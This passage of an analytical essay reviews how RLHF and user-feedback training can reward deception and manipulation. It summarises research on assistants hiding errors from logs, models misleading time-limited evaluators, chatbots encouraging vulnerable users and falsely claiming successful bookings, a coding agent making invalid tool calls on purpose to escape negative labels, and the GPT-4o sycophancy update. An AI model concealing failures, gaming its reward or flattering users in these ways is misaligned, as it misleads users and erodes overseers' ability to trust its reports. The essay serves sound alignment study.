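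In an earlier paper, *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) formally separate the two kinds of label. They describe a feedback provider whose true feedback passes through a "corruption function" before it reaches the learning agent. In their example of a personal assistant, the function is the difference between the preferences a user reports and the user's idealised preferences before any manipulation. Standard reinforcement learning assumes there is no such difference. The researchers also built a simulated world in which the reward is stored as the distance between two blocks that the agent can push.

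### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

The concealing assistant benefits because users can't see everything. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the general effects of preference training when people judge from partial observations.

Let G be the total reward a person would give to a course of events after seeing all of it. The person sees only some observations, forms beliefs about what could have produced them, and averages G over those beliefs. Call that average G_obs. The person then chooses between two courses of events according to the usual logistic formula, but with G_obs in place of G. A trainer who assumes that the person saw everything will therefore recover G_obs. The trainer wants to maximise a policy's average G, written J, but training maximises its average G_obs, written J_obs.

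When G_obs is above G, the difference is an overestimation error, and when it is below, an underestimation error. Lang and colleagues define two failures relative to a reference policy, here the truly best one:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference, and a higher J_obs.
- Overjustification: the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference, and a lower J.

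They prove that if the trained policy, which is best by J_obs, is not among the best by J, and the reference is not among the best by J_obs, then the trained policy must show at least one of these failures. The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the person observes, but it assumes nothing about what the system intends. For any policy, J_obs − J equals its average overestimation error minus its average underestimation error. The trained policy has a higher J_obs than the reference and a lower J, so its J_obs − J is larger. It must therefore have more overestimation error than the reference, which is deceptive inflation, or less underestimation error, which is overjustification, or both.

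In Lang and colleagues' main example, an assistant tries to install CUDA, a software package for graphics cards, and the user judges it by a log. The assistant can redirect error messages so that they never reach the log. An empty log could then mean a hidden failure, or that the assistant never tried. Suppose, for illustration, that half of attempts succeed. A success is worth 3, a visible failure −1, a hidden failure −2 because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing, and no attempt 0. Leaving errors visible is worth 1 on average, and hiding them is worth 0.5. But a user who thinks there is only a 10% chance that an empty log hides a failure will value that log at −0.2, so hiding errors will appear to be worth 1.4 on average. Hiding errors will look worse than leaving them visible only if the user puts that chance above 50%. Lang and colleagues calculated a similar threshold for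 their own version, and the policies they trained switched behaviour exactly where the theory predicted.

But more suspicion is not always better. In a second example, the log shows nothing when an installation succeeds, and a suspicious user assumes the system did nothing. Training then favours long, detailed logs that the user would rather not read, which is called overjustification. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that they did last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

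### What remains identifiable

A trainer who knows how people interpret what they see can do better, but this knowledge is not always enough to determine G. With unlimited comparisons, the trainer learns the evaluator's averages up to a constant. The comparisons cannot reveal any change to G that leaves all those averages the same. Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes the *ambiguity* and write it as ker B ∩ im Γ, where B is the matrix of the person's beliefs and Γ turns rewards for single states into totals. The feedback determines G, up to a constant, if and only if this set contains only zero.

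In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the feedback is ambiguous and gives only the average value of the two cases. If the user thinks that 10% of successes involved suppression and values a success at 3 on average, both cases could be worth 3, or the ordinary case could be worth 2 and the suppressed one 12, since 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3. A trainer who chose the second pair of values would teach the assistant to hide errors, even with a perfect model of the user. In the example with the long logs, the ambiguity vanishes because each total must be the sum of the rewards for individual states, which rules out every alternative.

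Lang and colleagues tested this correction with a simulated evaluator in four cases where standard training had produced the wrong policy. Modelling the evaluator's beliefs produced the right policy in three of them, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed in the fourth because of the remaining ambiguity. They also prove that where there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred rewards. The correction is difficult to apply in practice because nobody has a matrix of what real users believe about an assistant's hidden work.

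The theory assumes that people's beliefs about the world shape their feedback, even when their goals stay the same. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this assumption with 211 participants. Participants gave feedback on routes across a grid for a character who wants a cookie and must not fall into holes. They compared routes, corrected them, and placed obstacles. Some had read that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery near the edges, and none of them saw the character move. With all three feedback methods, participants who had read that the ground was slippery favoured routes further from the holes. The estimated direct and indirect effects add up to a shift of about one standard deviation.

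The randomisation supports the claim that the text changed the feedback. Shaheen and colleagues estimate that between a third and just over half of the effect occurred because the text changed participants' beliefs about slipping. This estimate is less secure, because they did not randomise the beliefs and some participants may have done what they thought the text wanted. The overall effect is worrying for a trainer even without this estimate, since people often learn what an AI system's actions will do from text the system supplies.

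### Evaluators who have the evidence but not the time

People can also misjudge an answer even when they have everything they need to judge it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary preference training makes this worse. They used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked and could run it on their own test cases. The evaluators, 35 readers and 10 programming students, earned more for correct decisions.

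Wen and colleagues trained one version of the reading model on a reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, and another on a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. The false positive rate below is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

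| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Y rose, but correctness, which it was meant to track, barely improved in any of the three. The evaluators judged every output in the sample, so this is label distortion without missing labels.

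The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs often passed all the tests that evaluators wrote. The training reward encouraged the model to pass simple tests, but this result is more telling because the evaluators' tests were not used in training.

The evaluators tried as hard with the trained model as with the original. The readers used their full three minutes with both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, made more errors after the model was trained, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often,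 which suggests the flawed reward was the cause.

These results date from 2024, and the models had only 7 billion parameters. More capable models make fewer mistakes on tasks like these but may produce more convincing arguments for the ones they still make, so these percentages aren't reliable estimates for current systems. A later study of shopping advice, described below, found a similar gap between ratings and results with a newer model and real participants.

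### Exploiting particular users

A chatbot trained on its own users' ratings usually has a good deal of information about those users, whereas Wen and colleagues' models had none about the person who would judge them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this situation with users mostly simulated with Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained a chatbot starting from the same model, which already had safety training, and updated it after each batch of conversations on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down.

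| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Support for a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | To encourage the behaviour |
| Booking travel | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | The user takes the risk and enjoys it at first | To leave out the drawbacks |
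| Questions about politics | Agreement with the user's views | To endorse even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including the largest, with 27 billion parameters.

Williams and colleagues next changed the mix of therapy users so that only a minority rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the chatbot learned to give them harmful encouragement and to behave properly with everyone else. It identified them from background details about each user, which in the main experiment hinted at gullibility or independence. The effect persisted when the details didn't mention gullibility.

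Being rare does little to protect vulnerable users from a chatbot that can identify them. Suppose harmful encouragement raises approval from 20% to 85% among the 2% of users who are vulnerable and lowers it from 80% to 10% among everyone else. A chatbot that can't tell users apart would lose 67 percentage points of overall approval by encouraging everyone. If it could encourage only the vulnerable users, its approval among them would rise by 65 points, however few there are. Overall approval would rise by only 1.3 points, so detecting the change requires tests designed to find influence on a small minority.

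Williams and colleagues tried two obvious remedies, but neither worked well. First, they mixed standard safety data into the training data, up to 75% of the total. In the therapy setting, this hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, though it improved the chatbot's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, veto problematic conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings and instead learned to steer users away from booking at all. The veto is itself a selection step, because it removes the manipulation that GPT-4o-mini recognises and leaves subtler manipulation in the training data.

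The study's main weakness is its simulated users. The researchers wrote the prompts that made these users reward bad behaviour, and they concede that the setting with risky choices is unrealistic. The experiments therefore show how training on exploitable feedback affects a model, but they don't measure how common such feedback is. Still, the result for the 2% means that a small amount could be enough to produce bad behaviour, and companies do train on users' ratings. OpenAI did so for the ChatGPT update of April 2025, which it withdrew for sycophancy.

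### When the preferences themselves change

A user who approves because they believe a false report of a booking would withdraw that approval on learning the truth. It is less clear how to interpret approval from a user who knows all the facts but has come to want something different after months of conversation with a chatbot. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this case in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* by letting a person's reward function change over time, partly in response to the system.

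In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He now rates each showing at −100, but would rate each at +100 if he became a conspiracy theorist. Suppose the system does this ten times and doing nothing is worth zero. By Bob's original preferences, the total is −1,000. By his final preferences, it is +1,000. By the preferences he has at each moment, which change after the first showing, it is −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. All three totals describe the same events and use honest ratings, so more data would not settle which is right. Carroll and colleagues call this situation normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is best by every set of preferences the person could come to have.

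They compare eight possible targets.

| Whose evaluation counts | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores any objection the person had before the influence |
| The person at the start | Can lock in early preferences, and may still cause change |
| The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on improving on that path, and may still cause unwanted influence |
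| The person at each moment, but only for policies that leave the natural path of preferences unchanged | Often permits only inaction |
| The person at each moment, looking one step ahead | Misses long-term harm, and can still reward clickbait |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every set of preferences the person could reach, each of which must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

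Standard preference training of language models resembles the second target, because people judge an answer after reading it. Training therefore rewards the system for any change of mind that raises its rating. Defenders of this approach can say that people often understand their interests better in hindsight, but that hindsight comes after the system has influenced them.

Using the starting preferences doesn't remove the incentive to influence people, as an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life if he had it. A system that serves his present ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he is miserable. Limiting how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. A short horizon rules out slow manipulation but leaves out the delayed harm from clickbait, and extending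 the horizon to include that harm gives the system more time to benefit from influencing people.

A better formula would not resolve disagreements about the target. Therapy and teaching exist to change what people want and believe, and a rule against all influence would forbid them. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can describe a welcome change if the details of Bob's story are different. Defining Y* as the judgement of someone "adequately informed and not manipulated" doesn't solve this problem, because a trainer still needs a view of which changes count as manipulation. Almost any view is adequate for a hidden booking failure, but in Bob's case the answer depends on which view the trainer chooses.

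The choice of which preferences to use also determines what data a trainer lacks. A trainer can record people's starting preferences before the system has any effect, but can't observe the preferences that any of its users would have had without it. A company could estimate the average of those preferences by withholding the system from a random group, but that would not reveal what any particular user would have come to want.

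### The wording of the question

A system that asks for feedback can also affect the answer by how it words the question. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested whether wording could bring people's answers closer to the formula that the trainer assumes. Participants learned how many points each object on a grid was worth, then compared routes for a delivery vehicle. Compared with the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?", asking which path had better immediate outcomes shifted answers slightly but significantly towards the path with more total points. Asking which path reflected better decision-making produced no significant shift.

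In a version of the game with random teleportation, the researchers asked which path people would prefer "to start with", hoping to draw attention to where the vehicle ended up. Instead, the wording produced a significant shift towards judging the quality of the decisions. Each wording had only nine or ten participants, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. The unintended shift suggests that designers can't reliably predict what a new wording will do.

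The wording of the material people judge matters too. In a small survey reported in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), 15 people rated the harmfulness of two pairs of prompts from 1 to 100. The prompts in each pair meant the same thing but used different words. The average rating differed by 17.7 points within a pair, although the difference was statistically significant for only one pair.

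If the log doesn't store the exact question, a chatbot that switches from "Was anything wrong with this answer?" to "Did that help?" could appear to have improved. With that record, a trainer can treat the wording as part of q and compare randomly assigned wordings. The comparison would show how much the wording affects the feedback, but not which wording elicits the target judgement.

### Asking after the outcome is known

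If people approve because they expect a good outcome, one remedy is to ask them after they know the outcome. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of this to training. A simulated customer talks to a shopping assistant and decides what to buy. The customer rates the assistant only after a separate simulation shows whether the product meets the customer's needs. This second simulation may be inaccurate, but it has no access to the conversation, so the assistant can't make a product look better in it by describing the product more favourably.

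Liang and colleagues trained one version of Llama-3-8B on immediate ratings and another on these hindsight ratings, using a larger model to simulate the customers. They then tested each version with 100 real people. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only by asking the assistant. Participants rated the assistant before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. The utility score was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for an unsuitable product, and up to 1 for a suitable one, depending on its price relative to the cheapest suitable option.

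| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants received indistinguishable immediate ratings, although one left its customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. Immediate ratings correlated significantly with utility only for the other assistant, which was trained on hindsight, so that training also made immediate ratings more informative.

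The experiment suits the method because each participant had one clear requirement, the answers were written in advance, and the result was available at once. Medical or career advice may take years to prove right or wrong, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex cases with many stages would need a more adaptive simulation. Collecting hindsight ratings from real customers would also bring back non-response, since people with bad outcomes may have left by the time anyone asks.

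The experiment's feedback also has a gap. Participants who bought nothing learned nothing further, so an assistant that talked them out of a good purchase would not be corrected. This is the same selective-labels problem as with the rejected loan applicant, and Williams and colleagues' chatbot exploited it when it steered users away from booking. Liang and colleagues' simulations include a fuller form of hindsight, which reveals all the relevant information, but outside a simulation people usually can't find out how a purchase they didn't make would have turned out.

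Ratings given in hindsight also favour honesty only if most concealed failures have been discovered by then. For the earlier assistant that completes 60% of its tasks, suppose only 5% of users approve once they discover a concealed failure. If users discover a share h of the concealed failures before rating them, average approval for those tasks is (85 − 80h)%. Approval for admitted failures is 20%, so concealment still gets higher ratings unless h exceeds about 81%. Hindsight also can't correct for changed preferences, because the system has already influenced the person who gives the later judgement.

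### Asking someone other than the user

Williams and colleagues argue that paid annotators are harder to exploit than users because a model generally has no information about the particular annotator who will judge it. It can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. This protection disappears if the annotators hold the conversations themselves, because what they write reveals things about them.

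However, tricks that work on people in general are enough to do damage. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were independent of the system, had relevant experience and earned more for being right, but the trained models still misled them. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports experiments in which annotators failed to notice that researchers had swapped their stated preferences, and AI judges relied on superficial cues. Reward models learned the resulting errors without any visible change in the standard measures of their quality. Replacing human judges with AI ones may therefore exchange one set of exploitable weaknesses for another.

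A separate evaluator's access to information matters more than their identity. An evaluator who reads only the assistant's final message will accept a concealed failure about as readily as the user does, but one who can inspect the tool calls and check whether the booking exists can supply a label close to Y*. Such checks are expensive, so Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few judgements based on full information with many cheaper ones based on partial information.

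If the company chooses cases for full checking at random, it records the target judgement for those cases, and the judgement is missing completely at random for the rest, so the trainer can use standard missing-data methods. Checking 500 tasks would estimate the assistant's 60% success rate with a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, regardless of what the assistant told its users. The assistant must not be able to tell which tasks will be checked, or it could admit its failures on those tasks and conceal its failures on the others.

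## Repeated training on feedback the system has shaped

The errors described so far can all arise in a single round of feedback. But companies retrain their models repeatedly, and each round has four steps:

1. The current policy writes answers.
2. People label some of them.
3. The trainer refits the reward model to the labels.
4. The trainer updates the policy to earn more predicted reward, and the new policy starts the next round.

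An error in the first round's labels can therefore affect which labels the second round collects.

### How an option disappears

Suppose a chatbot can answer briefly or in detail, and 60% of readers approve of brief answers and 70% of detailed ones. Every reader rates honestly. In the first round, ten readers see each style, and by bad luck the brief style gets 7 approvals and the detailed one gets 5. With samples this small, the brief style gets more approvals about 24% of the time. The trainer uses the log-odds of recorded approval as the reward, sets τ = 0.1, and starts each update from the previous round's policy. Assume that from then on exactly 12 of every 20 readers approve of the brief style.

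| Round | Chance that an answer is detailed | Approvals of detailed answers so far | Approvals of brief answers so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 4,800 | 5 of 10 | 19 of 30 |
| 3 | 1 in 1.1 million | 5 of 10 | 31 of 50 |
| 4 | 1 in 150 million | 5 of 10 | 43 of 70 |

With 20 readers a round, the detailed style, which is the better one, has about a 1 in 240 chance of ever getting another label. The policy keeps showing the brief style, so that style's record drifts down to its true value. The loop therefore corrects overestimates but not underestimates such as the detailed style's record, which stays at 50%.

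The labels are still missing at random, since every choice depended only on the log. Positivity also holds in theory, because the chance of a detailed answer never quite reaches zero, but it no longer holds in practice. A real company collects far more than 20 labels a round, but it also has far more than two kinds of answer, and some kinds will get very few labels.

The result depends heavily on which model each update starts from. If the trainer restarts from the original model every round and refits on all the labels, the chance of a detailed answer recovers to 1 in 237 in round 3 and climbs towards 1 in 59. At that rate, the trainer would get a detailed label about every three rounds, which is enough to correct the mistake eventually. Always keeping the chance of each style at 5% or higher would produce at least one detailed label a round.

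Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found a similar difference when they ran four rounds of the loop with small language models. In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and a much larger reward model, standing in for people, labelled which answer was better. After one round, policies that had moved far from the original scored below zero on the larger model, even as their predicted reward rose. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original each time stayed above zero, though most of the gains came in the first three rounds. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best. Policies that continued from the previous round did much worse. Once they had gone wrong a second time, they did not recover, which Wolf and colleagues attribute to the shrinking variety of their outputs.

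Repetition helped in this experiment because the stand-in for people never changed, answered every question and could not be misled. But even honest, complete labels may not be enough if the policy never writes the answers that would expose an error. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately built such a case in *Alignment Tampering*. They trained a model so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", it produced either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the resulting pairs, only the winner mentioned "AI", while in 0.12% only the loser did. A survey of human judges found a similar imbalance.

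The feedback lacked comparisons between two good answers, one with the keyword and one without. On pairs that differed mainly in the keyword, GPT-4.1, the judge, preferred the version without it 79% of the time. On similar pairs generated with GPT-4.1-mini, the reward model scored the version with the keyword higher 77% of the time. It had learned roughly the opposite of the judge's preference, even though all the labels were sincere. Further training raised the share of answers mentioning "AI" from 19% to 100%. Repeating the loop did not remove the bias without lowering the quality of the answers. When Hahm and colleagues used the reward model to pick the best of several answers, this similarly amplified promotion of Tesla and Coca-Cola, sexist claims and self-preservation. They engineered the link between quality and bias in every case, so the experiments don't show how often such links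 arise by themselves.

### A policy that anticipates the next reward model

Ordinary preference training treats the reward model as fixed while it updates the policy. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, worked out what changes if the policy's update accounts for how its answers will train the next reward model. They treat the loop as a Stackelberg game, in which the leader (the policy) commits to a move and the follower (the reward model) responds to it.

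Write p for the policy's parameters and w for the reward model's. Let J(p, w) be the policy's average predicted reward minus the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model, and let w*(p) be the parameters that best fit the labels on the answers policy p writes. The leader's true objective is F(p) = J(p, w*(p)), and by the chain rule its gradient is

dF/dp = ∂J/∂p + (∂J/∂w) × (dw*/dp).

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, which standard methods follow. They leave out the second, the parameter-steering term, which measures how a change in the policy's answers would alter the reward model and, through it, the policy's reward.

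Influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, make the second term easier to interpret. The influence I of a labelled answer is the direction and distance that w* would move if that answer counted slightly more in the fit. Gauthier and colleagues prove that following the full gradient is the same as ordinary training on a different reward:

effective reward = predicted reward + g · I,

where g is the direction in which changing w would most increase the policy's average reward. An answer therefore earns a bonus if training on its label would make the reward model more generous to the policy, and a penalty if it would make the reward model stricter. The proof requires the reward model to have a unique best fit, in a strong sense that neural networks generally fail to satisfy. In the authors' own small network the condition failed at all 81 points where they tested it, although a simplified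 version of the correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the exact one.

*Alignment collapse* is the paper's term for the failure of standard training to reach the solution that a foresighted policy would reach. Predicted reward is true value plus an error, and training on it pushes the policy towards answers with large positive errors as readily as towards good ones. Retraining may correct the errors the policy has exploited, but by then the policy is exploiting others. The paper also describes retraining as reinforcing the exploited errors. It is harder to see how this would happen with truthful labels, unless the reward model is too simple to fit them or has lost the older data that would keep it accurate elsewhere.

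The proposed remedy, foresighted policy optimisation, adds the missing term back with an adjustable weight. Computing it exactly means inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter of the reward model, so the authors approximate it by the effect of a training step on the answer's own score. For a reward model fitted by squared error this gives

correction = (U − r) × s,

where U is the answer's true value, r is its predicted reward, and s measures how strongly a training step on the answer would change its score. Overrated answers lose reward and underrated ones gain it. Since nobody knows U in practice, a second version looks at how the answer's score changed between the last two versions of the reward model. If the score fell, the answer was probably overrated.

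### Results in toy settings and on Llama

In the simplest test, an "answer" was a list of 50 numbers, only three of which affected its true value. The reward model was linear, so it couldn't represent the peak in true value. Standard training inflated the 47 irrelevant numbers, raising predicted reward while true value fell. With the correction, the policy settled close to the best answer. A second test used a small neural network as the reward model, trained on the latest 50 labelled answers. Standard training approached the best answer and then drifted away, while the corrected version reached it.

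The correction in both tests used the true value U, which a trainer doesn't have. In the second test, two simpler remedies each largely eliminated the collapse: enlarging the network's two layers from 32 units to 256, and keeping every past label. Increasing the store of recent labels from 1 to 500 didn't reliably help. Wolf and colleagues also found that pooling all the labels worked best, so a trainer has good reason to try that before anything more elaborate.

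For the language-model test, Gauthier and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B over 500 rounds. In each round, the policy wrote eight answers to one prompt. The trainer picked the answer with the highest score, with or without the correction, and used it to update both the policy and the reward model. Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the finished systems on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

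| Comparison | First wins | Second wins | Ties | First's share, excluding ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using true preferences vs. standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63% |
| Correction using past reward models vs. standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 55% |
| Correction using true preferences vs. correction using past reward models | 446 | 232 | 139 | 66% |

The 63% result is inflated because that version consulted the source of the labels when it chose among the eight answers, and standard training did not. The 55% result is the fairer test of something a company could use, but the advantage is small and comes from a single training run (p = 0.03, one-sided).

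Another difficulty is that the labels came from a frozen copy of the original Llama model, which scored an answer by the probability it assigned to the text. A policy could score well by staying close to where it started, so the corrected versions may have won because they drifted less rather than because they learned preferences better. The version with true preferences also tended to decline questions, such as whether any common vaccine permanently modifies DNA. The standard version correctly answered that none does. The judge was instructed to penalize confident falsehoods, which probably favoured caution.

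### When anticipation helps and when it steers

On this account, a policy that anticipates its effect on the reward model is better aligned than one that ignores it. Armstrong and colleagues warned of nearly the reverse. In their example, a child who knew what each parent would say asked the one who would give the convenient answer. Yet the policy and the child both maximise their score under whatever reward function they end up with, and both know how their behaviour affects that function.

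What differs is the feedback, and a short calculation shows how much depends on it. Suppose the trainer fits the reward model by least squares to labels on the policy's current answers, and the model includes a constant that the trainer can adjust freely. At the best fit, the errors average to zero over those answers, so

average predicted reward = average recorded label.

A policy that anticipates full retraining therefore maximises the average recorded label, minus the usual penalty. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiments, a fixed formula or a frozen model supplies the labels, and the policy can't change the label any answer receives. The average recorded label therefore equals the average true value. Anticipating retraining helps because it makes the policy ignore reward-model errors that accurate labels will soon correct.

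If the policy can change the labels, foresight makes it seek ways to inflate them. For example, suppose s = 1 and the reward model gives a score of 5 to an answer whose true value is 2. A truthful label produces a correction of −3. But if the answer hides its flaw so well that people rate it 9, training will raise its score, and the correction becomes a bonus of 4. The version that compares successive reward models has the same weakness, because it measures only how the labels changed the scores.

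The assistant from the previous section could raise its approval from 62% to 88% by concealing failures. Suppose the reward model has seen few concealed failures and happens to score them low. Ordinary training then discourages concealment, at least at first. A policy that anticipated retraining would conceal failures anyway, because raters would tend to approve of the results and retraining on their labels would raise the score.

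Truthful labels aren't sufficient either. In Armstrong and colleagues' example, both parents can be sincere, yet the child still chooses its goal by choosing which parent to ask. Labels also have to refer to one standard that the system can't select. The two papers are therefore compatible, but the remedy is safe only for feedback the policy can't influence, such as full checks on randomly chosen tasks. Applying it to users' thumbs-up clicks could make the problem worse.

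### Loops in deployed products

Some AI products are now retrained on user feedback several times a day. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, retrains the model behind its code suggestions on whether programmers accept them, and takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next step. One model trained this way makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. For the same amount of use, programmers therefore accept about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and see fewer unwanted ones. This is an improvement, but a suggestion the model withholds produces no feedback, so if it withholds a useful kind by mistake, acceptance data will not reveal the error.

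Cursor's coding agent, Composer, has to call tools to read files or run commands. Its training process originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so those examples couldn't count against the model. Cursor reports that Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on some tasks, which removed their labels. Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks and makes an invalid call on 30 of the 40 it would fail. Discarding those 30 raises its recorded success rate from 60% to 86%, and the trainer's filter has made the labels missing not at random. Counting invalid calls as failures would prevent this particular way of avoiding negative labels.

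Cursor argues that reward hacking is harder when real users supply the feedback, because a hack that would pass a benchmark is less likely to satisfy people who are trying to get work done. That is plausible for code that either runs or doesn't. The argument also assumes, as Cursor acknowledges, that the reward captures what users want.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is the best-documented case of user feedback going wrong in a widely used chatbot. The update made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The company had noticed a problem by Sunday, changed the model's system prompt that night, and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

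By OpenAI's own account, the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, alongside changes involving memory and fresher data. Offline tests looked good, and the small share of users who received the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the users' approval and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

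The explanation is less certain. OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had likely amplified the shift. It called this an early assessment and said each change may have played a part. It also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. It didn't publish a comparison of the update with and without the thumbs signal, or say which versions of ChatGPT the clicks had come from. The case therefore fits the retraining loop but doesn't prove that the loop caused the problem. People outside the company also can't tell how much of the extra approval came from users who enjoyed flattery, from users it misled, or from a change in who clicked.

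The favourable A/B tests were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The thumbs ratings were also a training signal, so a good result could show that training had raised approval but not that the answers had improved. The testers provided a more independent check because they judged the model's behaviour directly.

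*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), published in November 2025, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said that users had preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that HH flattered users and did too much to keep conversations going. According to the article, the teams that investigated afterwards concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This conclusion is firmer than OpenAI's published explanation, but the article gives no data to support it.

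Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored, from late March, was itself one of those that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had described it as more balanced. OpenAI kept this version because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. Restoring an old model also leaves the newer one's feedback in the log. Unless each label is tagged with the model version it rates, a later model may be trained on ratings of the behaviour the company withdrew.

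In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That would help when users soon tire of flattery, but less when they come to depend on it.

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025, some users complained that the new model was colder and that they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back in response to the protests. By October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT was telling staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o for good on 13 February 2026, users protested again (Fortune, 2026), although only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Those users had stayed with GPT-4o by choice,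 so their protests are little evidence of what everyone else wanted.

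## How much hidden selection would overturn a preference update

A trainer can't tell from clicks alone how much of an update's approval came from a change in who clicked. But the trainer can calculate how strong hidden selection would have to be to reverse a decision, then judge whether selection that strong is likely. Statisticians call this a sensitivity analysis.

A company is deciding whether to train its chatbot towards a new response. It shows each of 1,000 people one comparison between the new response and the current one. Of these people, 400 leave a label, and 240 of those labels (60%) favour the new response. The company wants to adopt the new response only if most of the 1,000 people prefer it. With τ = 0.1, training on the recorded 60% would multiply the odds of the new response by about 58. We first assume that every label is honest and well informed.

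### What the labels establish on their own

If none of the 600 silent people prefer the new response, its overall share is 240 out of 1,000, or 24%. If all of them do, it is 840 out of 1,000, or 84%. In symbols,

P(R = 1) × P(Y = 1 | R = 1) ≤ P(Y = 1) ≤ P(R = 1) × P(Y = 1 | R = 1) + P(R = 0).

In *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026) derive these worst-case bounds for ratings on any scale and credit the result to the economist Charles Manski. The bounds are sharp, meaning every value between them is compatible with the log, so no other analysis of the same votes could narrow the range. The width of the range equals the share of missing labels, here 60 percentage points.

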